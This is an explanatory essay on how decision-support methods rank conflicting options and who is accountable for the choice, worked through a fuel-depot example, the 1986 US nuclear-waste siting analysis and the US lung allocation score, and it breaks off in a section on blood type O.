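# Decision-support AI: how systems rank conflicting options, and who answers for the choice

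## How decision-support systems compare options, and what accountability means

A decision-support system is software, or a formal analysis on paper, that compares options to advise a person or body with the authority to decide. Hospitals use them to rank patients for donor organs, lenders to score borrowers, employers to sort job applicants, and armed forces to propose targets. In the oldest kind, people write down how much each consideration counts. Many newer systems instead learn from past records how to score options, and some officials now ask a chatbot.

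In all these uses, people want things that conflict. The cheaper site is less safe, and the patient in most urgent need may not be the one who would live longest with a new organ. Any ranking of such options implies how much of one good is worth giving up for another, even if nobody chose that tradeoff deliberately. A human then makes the formal decision, but that decision may settle little if the ranking has already determined which thirty of three hundred applications the human reads. So it matters how the system produces the ranking and who has to answer for the choice.

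### Four sites and two criteria

For example, an agency might have to choose a site for a fuel depot. The sites are its *options*, the things to choose between or rank. The agency compares them on two *criteria*, cost and safety, and scores each site from 0 to 1 on both. A higher score is always better, so a high cost score means a cheap site.

| Site | Cost | Safety | Weighted sum, 0.4 on cost | Weighted sum, 0.6 on cost | Worst score |
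|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.340 | 0.360 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.608 | 0.622 | 0.58 |

Site C can be ruled out immediately because sites A, B and D are all cheaper and safer. C is a *dominated option*, meaning that another option matches or beats it on every criterion and beats it on at least one. Ruling it out doesn't require weighing cost against safety, but it does assume that these are the only criteria. If local consent were added as a criterion, and only C's neighbours wanted the depot, C would no longer be dominated.

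Choosing among A, B and D takes two further ingredients. A *weight* is a number stating how much one criterion counts against the others. An *aggregation rule* turns an option's results on several criteria into one score or rank. The most familiar rule is the weighted sum: multiply each score by the weight of its criterion and add up. If cost has weight w and safety has the rest, 1 − w, then

A scores 0.9w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 + 0.5w

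B scores 0.5w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 − 0.3w

and A beats B exactly when w exceeds 0.5. That is convenient, since nobody has to defend a precise weight. The agency only has to settle which side of 0.5 it is on.

The scores don't determine how to weigh cost against safety, because that depends on how much one is willing to pay to avert a death, which no survey of the sites can measure. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of a point on cost represents $60 million and a tenth of a point on safety represents one expected death. Site A is then $240 million cheaper than Site B but has four more expected deaths. A weight of 0.5 on cost implies a willingness to pay up to $60 million to avert one death, and a weight of 0.75 lowers that to $20 million.

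Cahn (2022), in *Business and/or Ethics?*, makes a similar argument about companies that weigh profit against an ethical criterion. The weights reflect the decision-maker's own values, so another decision-maker might choose differently. She cites Keeney and Raiffa, who set out multiattribute utility analysis in the 1970s, for the view that such problems have "no objectively correct solution". Cahn goes further, arguing that when two criteria share no common measure, no weighting is ethically justifiable and any choice is arbitrary. That seems too strong for the depot. An agency that spends money on safety anywhere already trades money against safety, and one can at least ask it to do so consistently.

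No site dominates site D, yet no weight makes it win. A beats D whenever w is above about 0.42, and B beats D whenever w is below about 0.59, so together those ranges cover every weight. This happens because an imaginary site halfway between A and B, with scores of 0.7 and 0.6, would beat D on both criteria. Its weighted sum is the average of A's and B's, so at any weight at least one of A and B scores as high as the imaginary site, and therefore higher than D.

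Changing the aggregation rule can change the ranking even when the scores stay the same. Ranking each site by its worst score puts D first with 0.58, ahead of B with 0.50 and A with 0.40. People have a reason to use this rule if they think that no saving makes up for poor safety and no level of safety makes up for a ruinous bill, and a reason not to if they think the money saved at A could buy more safety somewhere else. A weighted sum with 0.6 on cost puts A well ahead, but if the agency first excludes every site with a safety score below 0.5, A is removed and D beats B by 0.622 to 0.620. The aggregation rule is therefore as much a value judgement as the weights are, though probably fewer people notice it, because it tends to come with the software.

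### Pairwise comparison, distance and outranking

The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), devised by the mathematician Thomas Saaty, uses pairwise comparisons instead of scores. An assessor states how many times better option A is than option B on a criterion such as cost, and does the same for every pair of options and every pair of criteria. The answers fill a square matrix in which the entry for B against A is one divided by the entry for A against B. If the answers are perfectly consistent and A is twice as good as B, and B three times as good as C, then A is six times as good as C. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (Mazurek and Calvo, 2025) points out that people are rarely this consistent. The analyst therefore needs a way to derive one list of priorities from partly contradictory answers. Saaty used the matrix's principal eigenvector, while a rival method uses the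 geometric mean of each row. In the original "distributive" version of AHP, the options' priorities on each criterion add up to 1, and a weighted sum then combines the criteria.

TOPSIS (Technique for Order of Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution) ranks options by their distances from two reference points. *TOPSIS-RAD* (Costa, Lima and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps. The analyst divides each score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores on that criterion, then multiplies the result by the criterion's weight. The ideal point takes the best value that any option reached on each criterion, and the anti-ideal point takes the worst. An option's final score is its distance from the anti-ideal divided by the sum of its distances from both points, so an option that matched the ideal would score 1. For the depot, the ideal combines the cost of A with the safety of B, and the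 anti-ideal is C. With equal weights, TOPSIS ranks B first and D second, narrowly ahead of A, whereas the weighted sum ties A and B and places D behind them.

Outranking methods, such as the ELECTRE family that began in France in the 1960s, compare options in pairs instead of giving each a single score. One option outranks another if the criteria on which it does at least as well carry enough weight, and if it is not drastically worse on any other criterion. If cost has a weight of 0.6, outranking requires 0.6 of the total weight, and any gap above 0.3 acts as a veto, then A outranks D, and D outranks B. But A does not outrank B, because it trails by 0.4 on safety, and B does not outrank A, because safety has a weight of only 0.4, so the two are incomparable. This is arguably the accurate result, though an agency that wants one winner then needs a further procedure. Wang and Triantaphyllou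 (2008), who studied ELECTRE, remark that different methods may answer the same problem differently, as they do for the depot.

### How an added option can reverse a ranking

We return to A and B alone and rank them by distributive AHP, with a weight of 0.6 on cost. If the assessor's ratios match the scores in the table, A gets 0.9/1.4 = 0.64 of the cost priority and B gets 0.36. On safety, A gets 0.33 and B gets 0.67. A ranks first overall, by 0.52 to 0.48.

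Then somebody adds site E, which is almost as cheap as A but very unsafe. It scores 0.85 on cost and 0.10 on safety. A dominates E, so nobody would choose E. But adding it raises the total of the cost scores from 1.4 to 2.25, and the total of the safety scores only from 1.2 to 1.3. This shrinks A's lead on cost a lot and B's lead on safety only slightly, so B now wins by 0.38 to 0.36.

This is a *rank reversal*. TOPSIS produces one from the same numbers. A leads B by 0.57 to 0.43 without E, but B leads A by 0.63 to 0.56 when E is included. In TOPSIS, this happens because E lowers the anti-ideal's safety score to 0.10, which leaves B far above it. A plain weighted sum of the original scores avoids the reversal because A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.62 whatever else is on the list.

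Rank reversal has partial remedies. Deleting dominated options before ranking would remove E as it stands, but not a slightly cheaper E, scoring 0.95 on cost, which no site dominates and which still puts B first under AHP. Saaty and Vargas proposed an "ideal mode" of AHP that divides scores by the best score on each criterion instead of by the total, and adding E at 0.85 does not change the best scores. For TOPSIS, several researchers suggest fixing the ideal and the anti-ideal in advance. Costa and colleagues object that the limits of a criterion are often unknown, and that when an option falls outside them, the analyst must either discard it or move the reference points, which allows rank reversal again. In their own variant, the decision-maker sets a minimum acceptable level and a desired level for each criterion, but they have so far demonstrated it only on toy examples.

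Mazurek and Calvo trace a long dispute over whether reversal is a fault. Saaty and Vargas hold that a new option may legitimately change the context of a decision, while critics such as Dyer hold that a preference between two options should not depend on an irrelevant third. Saaty's side has some merit, since the agency might learn from E that cheap sites are easy to find and that cost therefore deserves less weight. But the agency can then change the weight and say so. In the arithmetic above, the balance between cost and safety shifted without anyone deciding to shift it, and whoever draws up the list of options could exploit that.

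A ranking can also change when the options stay the same. For a planned space station near the Moon, NASA had astronauts compare 20 capabilities in pairs, marking only which of the two mattered more. Under NASA's manual, each "more important" counted as a ratio of 2. Mazurek and Calvo varied that ratio for six of the capabilities. At a ratio of 2, trash removal ranks just above a room table, with priorities of 0.1632 and 0.1615. At a ratio of 6, the table ranks higher, by 0.1465 to 0.137, and the switch comes between 3 and 4. The effect is small, since the top two places did not change, but it occurred without any astronaut changing an opinion. Mazurek and Calvo also prove that priorities calculated with the geometric mean keep their order, because strengthening all the preferences in this way raises every ratio, and therefore every priority, to the same power.

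In *Closing a 17-Year Gap*, Cabral, Giarda and colleagues (2025) ran three tests on 27 combinations of method and data that they reproduced from published work. They first worsened each losing option in turn, and the winner kept its place in 26 of the 27 combinations. They then ranked the options two at a time, and the results violated transitivity (if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C) in four combinations. Finally, they rebuilt a full ranking from the pairs, and it differed from the original in 13. These rates may not apply to decisions in the field, because the combinations are published examples and not a sample of those decisions. Still, the full order looks much less stable than the winner does under the first test, which is awkward for any system that outputs a full ranking.

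### Scores that predict an outcome

Unlike the methods above, a *predictive score* does not require anyone to state weights or preferences. It is a model's estimate of a future outcome, based on past records, that an organisation uses to rank or sort people or things.

With a trained model, the value judgement moves to the choice of outcome to predict. Suppose the agency trains a model on the records of earlier depots. If the model predicts construction cost, and its predictions match the table, the order is A, D, B, C. If it predicts accidents, the order is B, D, A, C. Choosing the outcome thus has the same effect as giving one criterion a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0, except that no weight appears for a critic to question. (Engineers do call the numbers inside a model "weights", but those numbers govern how inputs combine into a prediction, and nobody chose them to express how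 much cost or safety ought to count.) The outcome also has to be something that people recorded, so a model of accidents predicts only reported accidents, and sites differ in how diligently they report.

Setting a threshold involves a second judgement, about how bad one kind of error is compared with another. Many systems flag every case above some predicted probability, for example for inspection. Suppose the predicted probability p is accurate, and call the harm of missing a true case m and the harm of a needless inspection c. Inspecting makes sense when p × m exceeds (1 − p) × c, which puts the threshold at p = c/(c + m). An agency that sets its threshold at 0.2 is therefore acting as if a missed case were four times as bad as a needless inspection, while one that sets it at 0.5 is treating the two as equally bad. Any threshold implies such a ratio, though few agencies would describe it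 that way.

Predictive scores have one advantage over weights, which is that an auditor can check them against what later happened. This check tests how well the model predicts its chosen outcome, but not whether that outcome was the right thing to rank by.

### Overriding a recommendation

*Human oversight* is a duty or practice in which a person monitors a system's output and can correct or reject it. An *override* is a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation, such as when the software ranks option A first and the official picks B.

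*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a system's output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. How often a reviewer overrides the system is not enough to reveal this bias. If ten of 100 recommendations are wrong and a reviewer overrides ten, the reviewer may have caught all ten errors, or may have accepted them all and rejected ten good recommendations. To detect automation bias, researchers run experiments in which they know that the advice is wrong and that the reviewer has enough evidence to recognize the error.

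When a ranking is built on weights, an official who picks B over A because lives matter more to her than the weights imply is substituting one value judgement for another, not correcting an error. Whether she should be free to do so depends on who had the authority to set the weights, not on evidence about the sites.

### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

People use "accountability" for nearly everything good in an organisation, so a narrow definition helps. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European government, Bovens defines it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a parliament, court, auditor, professional tribunal or superior, and an actor often answers to several at once, each with its own standards.

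Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens includes them because the possibility of consequences, even if the forum imposes none, separates being called to account from merely handing over information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because "sanctions" would exclude forums such as ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but often secure redress.

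Publishing the depot's weights provides transparency, which a forum needs, but this is not yet accountability under this definition because it does not by itself bring the agency before a forum. Consulting the neighbours beforehand is participation, whereas accountability in this sense looks back at conduct. An official who tells a parliamentary committee that A ranked first has informed the committee without justifying anything. The committee would want to know why cost counted for 0.6, and why the agency added scores together when it could have set a minimum for safety.

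Moral responsibility is distinct from accountability and concerns whether somebody deserves blame or praise. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, uses two traditional tests. The person's act or omission must have been a cause of the outcome, and the person must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Legal liability is exposure to a penalty or a claim for damages under a particular law, and some laws impose it without any fault. One can apply without the others. A minister may have to answer to parliament for a clerk's mistake that the minister could not have prevented. An engineer may deserve blame for a careless default setting and never appear before any forum. Thompson observes that a court can fine an organisation, and so aid compensation and deterrence, even if philosophers never agree that organisations are moral agents.

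### The problem of many hands

Suppose the agency ran distributive AHP with E on the list, chose B, and spent $240 million more than it would have on A. Four parties helped cause that choice, though none seems very blameworthy. A consultant put E on the list for completeness. An analyst set the weight on cost at 0.6, and A would have won at 0.64. The *provider*, the organisation that developed the software and placed it on the market, made the distributive version the default. An official at the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system (here the agency), accepted the result. If any one of the four had acted differently, the agency would have chosen A.

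*Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) describes the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision in so many ways that it becomes hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for it.

Bovens describes four ways a forum can decide whom to hold accountable. It can treat the organisation itself as the actor. It can summon the person at the top, who takes the blame externally and deals with subordinates internally. It can make any one member answer for everyone, which Bovens thinks is suitable only in special circumstances, such as a small cabinet. Or it can judge each individual by their own contribution, as medical disciplinary tribunals do. He considers the individual approach far more adequate morally, but it is the hardest to carry out when many people contributed to the outcome.

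Thompson thinks forums give up too early on holding individuals responsible, because they accept bad excuses. One is "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If that excuse works for one person, it works for every possible replacement, and nobody is left to hold responsible. Ignorance excuses only people who were not negligent, and an executive need only have foreseen that mistakes of that kind were likely, not the particular mistake. The depot's provider would have a weak claim to this excuse, since researchers have written about rank reversal in AHP since the 1980s. "I had no choice" usually means that the speaker did not choose the range of alternatives. An official who sees only a shortlist is in that position, but she is still answerable for what she did with the alternatives she had.

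Cahn similarly argues that an algorithm that trades off criteria encodes someone's priorities, and she holds the people who chose and ranked the criteria responsible. She treats the "responsibility gap", the supposed lack of any human who can fairly answer for what a system did, as a perception created by layers of obscurity.

Thompson concedes that even after a forum has assigned every individual a proper share of blame, the shares may add up to far less than the harm. He proposes naming overseers in advance who are responsible for the organisation's design. They would watch for structural defects and correct them or recommend changes, and if they neglected this, everyone would know whom to blame. They must be independent of the people they watch and also know the work closely. Thompson admits that these requirements conflict, because much of that knowledge comes from years inside the organisation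 and from friends who still work there.

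## Choosing nuclear-waste sites in the United States, 1986

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required the US Department of Energy to find a place to bury the country's spent reactor fuel and other highly radioactive waste. The Secretary of Energy had to nominate at least five sites and then recommend three of them to the President for *characterisation*, which meant sinking shafts to the depth of the planned repository and testing the rock. The Department of Energy (1986) expected this work to cost more than $500 million per site, whether or not a repository was ever built there. Merkhofer and Keeney (1987), in *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites for the Disposal of Nuclear Waste*, put the cost at up to $1 billion.

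The department narrowed nine candidate sites to five. Yucca Mountain in Nevada is made of tuff, a volcanic rock, and Hanford in Washington State sits on basalt. Richton Dome in Mississippi, Deaf Smith County in Texas and Davis Canyon in Utah were salt sites. In December 1984 the department published draft assessments that ranked the five sites by three simple methods. It received more than 20,000 comments, many of them about the ranking, and responded by redoing the ranking as a *multiattribute utility analysis*. It also asked a board of the National Academy of Sciences to review the method.

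Multiattribute utility analysis extends the weighted sum in two ways. First, the analyst converts each result into a *utility*, a number for how desirable that result is, because the tenth unit of harm may matter more or less than the first. Second, when a result is uncertain, the analyst multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the products to get an *expected utility*.

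Six panels of technical specialists estimated how a repository would perform at each site. Four senior managers in the department's waste office supplied the value judgements in structured discussions with decision analysts. Neither group knew the other's estimates or trade-offs until the analysts combined them. This made it harder for either group to adjust its answers to favour a site, though a manager who knew the programme could presumably guess which site would cost the most.

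### Safety over 100,000 years

The department split the analysis at closure, when it would fill in the shafts and seal the repository. For the time after closure, its two objectives were to minimise harm to health over the first 10,000 years and over the next 90,000. Nobody can predict where people will live or what they will eat that far ahead, so the specialists estimated how much radioactive material would escape instead of how many people would die. They expressed the amount as a multiple of the limit that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had set for the first 10,000 years.

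They began with scenarios, such as movement on a large fault, a volcanic eruption, or people accidentally drilling into the repository. After practising on questions with known answers, they estimated the probability of each scenario at each site. They gave the expected course of events a probability of at least 96% at every site. Then they scored each site in each scenario from 0 to 10, first by secret ballot and then in discussion until everyone agreed. On the scale for the first 10,000 years, a score of 2 meant releases at the limit, and every two points above that divided the releases by ten, so a score of 10 meant a ten-thousandth of the limit.

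Next the managers had to judge how much a given reduction in releases was worth. The analysts asked them for midpoints: at what level y′ would it be equally desirable to go from the worst level down to y′ and from y′ down to zero? The answers lay so close to a straight line that the managers adopted one. With y₁ and y₂ for the releases in the two periods, as multiples of the EPA limit, the utilities are

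U₁ = 100(1 − y₁)

U₂ = 100(1 − y₂/9)

To weigh the periods against each other, the managers considered two imaginary repositories. Repository A leaks almost nothing for 10,000 years and then 100 times the limit over the next 90,000. Repository B leaks ten times the limit at first and almost nothing afterwards. One could prefer A because the regulations emphasise the early period, or B because its total leak is a tenth as large. The managers settled on treating them as equally good, partly because the two leak at about the same rate per year while they are leaking. If k₁ and k₂ are the weights of the two periods, that means

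99.99k₁ − 1011.11k₂ = −900k₁ + 99.99k₂

and since the weights add up to 1, k₁ is 0.526 and k₂ is 0.474.

All five sites did extremely well, with expected utilities of 99.99 for Richton Dome and Davis Canyon, 99.98 for Deaf Smith and Yucca Mountain, and 99.76 for Hanford. Hanford's predicted releases were about 22 times those of the best sites, but only 0.0024 of the EPA's limit. The EPA associated that limit with about ten early cancer deaths over 10,000 years for every 1,000 tonnes of waste, and the repository was to hold 70,000 tonnes. The limit therefore corresponds to about 700 deaths over that period, Hanford's releases to fewer than two, and Richton Dome's to less than a tenth of one.

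The order of the sites did not change when the analysts moved all the weight to the early period, or 90% of it to the late one, or when they assumed the release estimates were wrong by a factor of ten. But the Department of Energy conceded that errors of human judgement, or an unidentified escape route, could matter more than the small differences between the sites.

### Deaths, landscapes and dollars before closure

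For the roughly 80 years before closure, the department used 14 measures. Eight counted deaths, separating workers from the public, radiation from accidents, and the repository from transport. Three covered environmental damage, one disruption to local communities, and two cost. Deaths and costs have natural units, but the panels had to build scales for the environmental and community measures. On the aesthetic scale, for example, level 4 meant one major effect on views or noise and level 6 meant three. The managers judged level 4 to be a third as bad as level 6.

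The managers then priced every kind of harm in money. They valued averting a death among the public at $4 million and averting a worker's death at $1 million. One per cent of the worst aesthetic damage counted for $1 million, and one per cent of the worst community disruption for $5 million. If Cᵢ is the amount of harm i at a site and Kᵢ is its price in millions of dollars, the site's utility is

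u = 121 − (1/200) × (K₁C₁ + K₂C₂ + … + K₁₄C₁₄)

The numbers 121 and 200 only put the result on a scale from 0 to 100, so one point of utility is worth $200 million. The table gives the results in dollars and adds up deaths across the eight measures.

| Site | Utility after closure | Expected deaths before closure | Harms other than cost, $ million | Costs, $ million | Total, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
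| Yucca Mountain | 99.98 | 40 | 154 | 8,900 | 9,054 |
| Richton Dome | 99.99 | 39 | 203 | 9,970 | 10,173 |
| Deaf Smith | 99.98 | 43 | 193 | 10,620 | 10,813 |
| Davis Canyon | 99.99 | 44 | 300 | 11,640 | 11,940 |
| Hanford | 99.76 | 72 | 142 | 14,350 | 14,492 |

Yucca Mountain comes out $5.4 billion ahead of Hanford, and cost accounts for the entire difference. On all other factors combined, Hanford ranks first, and only $158 million separates the best site from the worst.

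Cost decided the order of the sites, even though the department's own siting guidelines placed it in the least important group of considerations for the period before closure. A criterion's influence depends on how much the options differ on it as well as on its weight, and the sites differed by billions of dollars but by a few dozen deaths at most. Calling cost "least important" doesn't settle the ranking until somebody states how many dollars should count for as much as one death.

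The analysts then combined the utilities for the periods before and after closure. The guidelines gave primary importance to safety after closure, but the sites hardly differed on it, so Richton Dome overtakes Yucca Mountain only if the period after closure gets about 99.8% of the weight. Hanford had the lowest total utility in both periods, so it came last at any weight.

### The Secretary's recommendation

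The trade newsletter The Radioactive Exchange reported in *WA, NV, TX Selected for 1st HLW Repository* (1986) that Energy Secretary John Herrington announced the choice of Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith and Hanford on 28 May, with the President's approval. The analysis had ranked these sites first, third and fifth. The law left the recommendation to Herrington, and the department had written in advance that the analysis would not be the only basis for it.

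The Department of Energy's *Recommendation by the Secretary of Energy of Candidate Sites for Site Characterization* (1986) sets out the Secretary's reasons in nine pages. He moved Hanford up the order by arguing that cost should count for little at this stage, and that without it Hanford was the most desirable site, which he called "a telling factor". Hanford was also the only basalt site, and the law asked for different types of rock where practicable. He applied this rule after the cost argument, and it changed nothing because the three sites he already preferred were in three different types of rock.

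The argument about cost has some merit. The department was choosing sites to study, and studying them would cost about the same anywhere. It could weigh the cost of building a repository later, once it understood the sites better. The estimates were also rough. The repository alone was estimated to cost $8.4 billion to $17.4 billion at Hanford and $4.9 billion to $10.1 billion at Yucca Mountain, so the ranges overlap. But the analysts wrote that they were reasonably confident about how the sites ranked on cost, if not about the amounts.

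The three recommended sites are the top three if cost is ignored. Hanford makes the top three only if a dollar of cost counts for less than about 1.4 cents against the other harms. That threshold is equivalent to keeping cost at full weight and valuing a death among the public at about $290 million instead of $4 million, with the dollar value of every other harm raised in proportion. It is hard to believe that anyone in the department held those values.

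Even with cost left out, Hanford's first place depends on how workers' deaths are valued. Hanford had by far the most expected deaths, mainly because a repository there needed more mining labour, and most of those deaths would be among workers. The managers had valued a worker's death at a quarter of the figure for a member of the public. If both are valued at $4 million, Hanford drops from first to fourth, with harms other than cost totalling $229 million at Yucca Mountain, $292 million at Deaf Smith, $296 million at Richton Dome and $309 million at Hanford.

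The Secretary also argued that discounting spending that lay decades ahead would sharply reduce Hanford's costs, though he gave no figure. The analysts had deliberately left costs undiscounted, partly because the timing of the spending and the right discount rate were uncertain. Discounting may well be the better practice, but the Secretary changed the treatment of cost when he already knew which site it would help, whereas the managers had set their prices without seeing the estimates.

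### The best set of three

The diversity argument is better than the Secretary's use of it. The department used multiattribute utility analysis to score each site on its own, but it needed to choose three sites to study, so that at least one good site would remain if the others turned out to be flawed. A site that is mediocre by itself can still be valuable in a set if it is unlikely to fail for the same reason as the others.

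The Department of Energy recognised this, compared the decision to choosing a portfolio, and promised to examine combinations of sites separately. But its recommendation contains no calculation for any set of three sites. Keeney later worked on the portfolio problem. A small example with invented probabilities shows what such a calculation involves.

Suppose each site has a 0.2 chance of failing for reasons of its own, and there is also a 0.2 chance that salt has some flaw that rules out all the salt sites. The set already contains Yucca Mountain and Richton Dome. Richton Dome is a salt site, so it fails with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, and both fail with probability 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072. The chance that all three sites fail is 0.046 if the third is Deaf Smith, which is also in salt, and 0.014 if it is Hanford, which is not.

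Hanford would cost more, but the department would build there only if the other two sites failed. Given the totals in the table, Hanford is the better third choice if ending up with no usable site is worse than spending about $17 billion. Including the site that ranked last can therefore be defended despite its cost.

This defence does not justify choosing Deaf Smith. Yucca Mountain was the only tuff site and Hanford the only basalt site, so any set with three kinds of rock had to include both of them and one salt site. Any of the salt sites would have provided the third kind of rock, and the analysis put Richton Dome ahead of Deaf Smith by $640 million.

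The Secretary preferred Deaf Smith because it nearly always ranked in the top three across different groupings of the measures, while Richton Dome ranged from first to fourth. The eleven groupings the analysts had published confirm this, with Deaf Smith in the top three in ten of them and Richton Dome in seven. But Richton Dome ranks above Deaf Smith in seven of the eleven. The four in which Deaf Smith ranks higher all leave out cost and include the same environmental and community scores. Counting top-three places is itself an aggregation rule, and not a good one, because the groupings overlap and it counts some measures repeatedly.

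### What reviewers and Congress did with it

Anyone with the two documents could do this arithmetic, because the department had printed the estimates, the prices and the names of the four managers who set them. Without that information, a critic in Mississippi or Washington State could have complained that the choice looked strange, but could not have shown which assumption produced it. With it, the critic could ask the Secretary why a dollar should count for so little, or why a miner's death should count for a quarter as much as a driver's. In Bovens's terms, the disclosure provided transparency but not yet accountability.

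The National Academy's board thought that the heavy influence of cost confirmed its view that the method served mainly "to illuminate the factors involved in a decision". The Secretary quoted the board in his support. The board's remark justifies departing from the ranking, but it gives no basis for choosing one departure over another. The board had also asked the department to compare how escaped material might reach people at the different sites. The department replied that contaminated groundwater should not reach the surface at any of them within the period studied, which left wells and boreholes as the likely routes.

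Weiner and Quiggle later re-examined the analysis using their own scales. All five sites had utilities above 80 after closure, but these were more spread out than the department's. The utilities before closure were also more spread out, and factors besides construction cost drove the result. Cost therefore seems to have dominated partly because of how the panels and managers built their scales, which testing only the dollar estimates would not have revealed.

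In 1987 Congress amended the Act and directed the department to study only Yucca Mountain, the site the analysis had ranked first. Dropping the other two sites saved between $1 billion and $2 billion in characterisation, but it left no other site under study in case Yucca Mountain proved unusable. With the invented probabilities above, the chance of ending up with no usable site is 0.2 if the department studies only Yucca Mountain, and 0.014 if it also studies Richton Dome and Hanford. The department could in principle study a second site if the first one failed, but it would need a new law and would have lost the intervening years.

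## Ranking patients for donor organs

A transplant network ranks patients again for every donated organ, whereas the Department of Energy ranked five sites once. A patient who ranks low may die before the next organ arrives. KSAT's *How the US organ transplant system works and what to ask* (2026) put the US waiting list at about 100,000 people, compared with just over 49,000 transplants in 2025.

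Doctors could give an organ to the patient who would otherwise die soonest or to the patient who would gain the most years of life. These are often different people, because a patient close to death may also do badly after surgery. Both rules neglect patients who are hard to match. A short woman needs small lungs, and someone with antibodies against common tissue types would reject most organs. Such patients can wait much longer than others who are equally ill, and the people who set allocation policy have to decide how many lives or years of life, if any, to give up to shorten that wait.

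### The lung composite allocation score

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes US allocation policy, and the federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) supervises it. Until 2023 the OPTN sorted lung patients into 36 classes by distance from the donor, blood type and age, and compared how ill they were only within a class. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) explains that a patient 251 nautical miles away therefore could not move ahead of a much healthier one at 249.

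Since March 2023 the OPTN has instead used a *composite allocation score*, a weighted sum from 0 to 100. The weights below come from OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025), which set out a change that took effect in May 2026.

| Component | What earns points | Weight before May 2026 | Weight since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | Little time to live without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
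| Post-transplant survival | Long expected survival with one | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type | Few compatible donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies | Few compatible donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height | Few compatible donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Childhood | Joining the list before age 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Living donation | Having once donated an organ | 5 | 4.72 |
| Placement efficiency | A short distance between hospitals | 10 | 15 |

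Two of the components are predictive scores. Statistical models use facts such as age, diagnosis and oxygen needs to estimate d, the days a patient can expect to live in the next 365 without a transplant, and s, the days the patient can expect to live in the 1,826 after one. The policy converts these into points:

waiting-list points = 23.61 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1)/24

post-transplant points = 23.61 × s/1826

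The first formula follows a curve that rises steeply for the sickest patients. A patient whose expected survival drops from 330 days to 300 gains 0.4 points, while a drop from 60 days to 30 adds 4.4. HRSA's *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score* explains that the OPTN chose this shape because the most urgent patients may not survive until another offer. The second formula is linear and gives 4.72 points for each expected year of life.

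For antibodies and height, if p is the share of donors whom the patient cannot use, the points are

4.72 × (100^p − 1)/99

A patient gets 18.89 points for being a child, which equals the difference in waiting-list points between an adult who is sure to survive the year and one who is expected to live about 24 days.

### How the OPTN reached the weights

The OPTN's lung committee first asked what weights the old rules had implied. For adult donors, analysts found that proximity made up 81% of the priority, medical need and benefit 10%, blood type 5% and the patient's age 4%. Probably no one would have defended those weights in public.

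The OPTN then ran an exercise based on the analytic hierarchy process, in which 196 people compared the criteria in pairs. They favoured children, survival before and after transplant, and patients who are hard to match. Efficiency ranked low except among staff of organ procurement organisations, the regional bodies that recover organs and offer them to hospitals. The participants were volunteers whom the OPTN reached through its website, meetings and emails, so their answers do not measure public opinion.

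Participants had given biological disadvantages about 40% of the weight, but the committee gave them 15%. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses national transplant data, simulated four sets of weights and later six more. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated how much each aim could gain at the expense of the others, and found that raising the weight for children above 30% would not benefit them further. The committee's final weights match one of the six later simulations, with equal weight on the two kinds of survival and 10% on efficiency. The public could comment in August and September 2021, and the proposal went to the OPTN's board that December.

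In the nuclear-waste analysis, the managers set their values without seeing the estimates for each site. The lung committee instead adjusted its weights after seeing how many simulated patients died. This gave the committee more room to favour a particular group, but it also let members see how their weights affected deaths in the simulation. Someone who assigns 40% to biological disadvantage cannot tell from that number alone how many deaths it would cause or prevent.

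### Two patients and one pair of lungs

Suppose a donor with blood type O dies, and two patients, Ruth and Carl, could both receive the lungs. Ruth is sicker. Without a transplant, she can expect to live 150 days of the next year, and Carl 250. With one, she can expect to live 1,100 days of the next five years, and Carl 1,400. Ruth has blood type O, and Carl has type A. Half of all donors are the wrong size for Ruth, compared with a fifth for Carl. Ruth's hospital is 700 nautical miles from the donor, and Carl's is 40. Both are adults without antibodies against donor tissue, and neither has donated an organ.

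| Points | Ruth, before May 2026 | Carl, before May 2026 | Ruth, since | Carl, since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | 5.90 | 1.83 | 5.57 | 1.73 |
| Post-transplant survival | 15.06 | 19.17 | 14.22 | 18.10 |
| Blood type | 5.00 | 0.30 | 4.72 | 0.29 |
| Height | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Placement efficiency | 7.90 | 9.99 | 8.25 | 14.76 |
| Total | 34.31 | 31.37 | 33.19 | 34.95 |

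Ruth would have received the first offer under the earlier rules, and Carl receives it now. Neither patient's health differs between the two calculations.

Carl now ranks first because the OPTN both raised the weight on efficiency from 10% to 15% and replaced the curve that turns distance into points. At 700 nautical miles, Ruth used to get 79% of the available efficiency points, and the new curve gives her 55%. She would still have been ahead by 1.6 points with the new weights and the old curve, and by 0.7 with the new curve and the old weights. A reader who knew only about the change in efficiency's weight could not have predicted the result.

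### The correction for blood type O

The old rules favoured patients whose blood type was identical to the donor's, but the new score dropped this preference. Patients with type O can receive only type O lungs, which patients with any other type can also receive. Type O patients therefore faced more competition for lungs.

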